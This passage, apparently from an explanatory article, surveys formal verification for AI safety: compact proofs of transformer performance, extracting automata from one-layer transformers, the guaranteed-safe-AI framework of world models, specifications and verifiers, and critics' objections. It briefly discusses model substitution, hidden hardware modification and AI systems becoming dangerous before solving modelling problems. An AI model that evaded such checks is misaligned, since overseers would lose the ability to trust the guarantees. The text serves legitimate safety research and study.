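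The main obstacle was small, patternless errors. A trained model follows its mechanism only approximately, and a proof must assume that the deviations combine in the worst way. A hundred deviations of 0.01 can add up to 1, although with random signs their sum would typically be about 0.1. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests relaxing worst-case bounds to estimates for the typical case. The Alignment Research Center's methods produce estimates of this kind, but without the certainty of a proof.

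The models in these experiments had a single attention layer and none of the other layers found in language models. The researchers also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. Zhang and colleagues studied a much larger model, GPT-2, but they proved only that a single attention head keeps attending to the same token within a tiny region. Their proofs give no bound on how well the whole model performs.

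### Replacing the model with an automaton

Another approach is to replace the transformer with a simpler machine and verify the simpler machine instead. A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Fast algorithms can decide whether a deterministic automaton accepts at least one text and whether two of them accept exactly the same texts. A weighted automaton assigns a number to each text, such as its probability.

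Agarwal and colleagues describe how to extract a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer. They set up a table with a row for every possible beginning p and a column for every continuation s. Each entry is f(ps), the model's output for the combined text. For example, if the output for a text of n tokens is always 1/2ⁿ, every row is a multiple of every other row, and an automaton with one state reproduces the model. In general, the number of states needed equals the rank of the table, which is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce every row. If the rank is too high, the method keeps only the most important components, which introduces some error.

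In the paper, the table's entries come from a recurrent network meant to reproduce the transformer's attention. As printed, this network normalises the result twice, and it requires the last token before it processes the first. Neither mistake affects the table, because the transformer itself can supply the entries.

The main obstacle is the size of the table, which has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and continuations of at most two tokens each. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the work required grows exponentially with length and that they have not tried the method on real models. They also propose a statistical test that uses only samples to check whether a model's outputs match a known automaton. By their formula, the test would need on the order of 100 million samples for texts of up to two tokens.

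A small equivalent automaton may not exist. If an automaton accepts any text, it accepts one with no more tokens than the automaton has states. The transformers built by Bergsträßer and colleagues accept no text shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, so an equivalent automaton needs at least about that many states. This is again a worst case, and a particular model could still have a compact approximation.

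### Guarantees relative to a world model

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope to get strong guarantees without understanding every part of a large network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the approach, which has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. Some advocates would let a powerful AI system propose a program, control policy or small network, but would use the proposal only if the system also supplied a proof that the proposal is safe.

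*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* gives a small working example. A language model writes the weights of a small network that chooses actions in a simulated environment. The environment model lists the possible states, the actions and the probability of each result. A typical requirement is that a robot has at least a 0.99 probability of reaching its goal without a collision. The program Storm computes this probability for the whole environment model instead of estimating it from simulations.

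In all 18 runs, with two language models and three environments, the first policy written achieved the best possible probability. The researchers also set a more complex requirement about fuel reserves, and all six runs ended with a policy that met it. In one of these runs, correcting the network on examples of good actions had raised its accuracy to 98.4% but broken the safety requirement. The model checker found the violation, and the language model fixed it in one round. The guarantee applies to the policy in the modelled environment, but not to the language model that wrote the policy or to a real robot whose surroundings differ from the modelled ones.

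### Objections and replies

Critics argue that this last gap is too wide for strong guarantees against the most serious risks. For example, engineers formally verified the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but the proof covered errors in the program, not the physical landing. The critics argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require modeling its effects on the human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A chatbot's effects are also hard to model because they depend on who reads its answers and what those people do next.

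Defenders of the approach reply that this objection applies to a much broader claim than theirs. They don't propose to prove that arbitrary DNA is harmless. Their examples are narrower, such as a synthesis machine that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, or a computer that no one can log into without the right credentials. This correction is fair, and such specifications are much easier to write. But they also guarantee less, since a machine that rejects every pathogen on a list may still produce a new one.

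The system in use may also differ from the one that the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which model is answering, and a machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. Advocates propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. That would make substitution harder, but confidence in the hardware would again depend on a physical model and inspections.

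Critics also doubt that this approach would be competitive. They expect that requiring a generated program with a proof for every potentially dangerous application would give far less useful results than a general AI system that acts directly. Advocates answer that a system without a proof shouldn't act in dangerous settings at all. The loss of usefulness probably depends on the task. It may be small for a controller of a machine with a few well-understood states, but no one has a world model for open-ended advice or research.

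The alternative is to verify the large model itself, but the two sides disagree about whether interval bounds are useful for this. Critics expect them to be useless for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters running in 8-bit arithmetic. Advocates point out that verifiers can track dependences between numbers and split the region into cases, but critics reply that tracking every dependence takes exponential time. Results so far favour the critics, since even the improved methods lose precision quickly within the first layers of GPT-2. Separately, if an adversary who controlled every rounding error could make a model behave dangerously, no method could prove the model safe against such errors, because the claim would be false.

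### What faster proof search would change

AI systems can now find machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematical theorems, and advocates expect them to do the same for safety properties, which could remove much of the human work. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found such a proof, because a simple program can check each step. Finding the mechanism that makes a proof short is also a search problem, so AI systems might extend compact proofs to models that are too complicated to analyse by hand.

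Better search doesn't help if no short proof exists. For a ReLU network, one bad input is a short proof that a specification fails. But most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some true safety properties have only extremely long proofs. It is unknown whether the properties that matter for real models are among them. Training may avoid this problem by producing models that have short proofs, as it does for image classifiers.

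Proof search also doesn't determine which specification and world model to use. AI systems can help write both, but critics doubt that these systems will solve the hardest modelling problems before becoming dangerous themselves. A proof checker can't determine whether a specification is adequate. For example, it would accept a correct proof that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a banned list, even if the list omitted smallpox.
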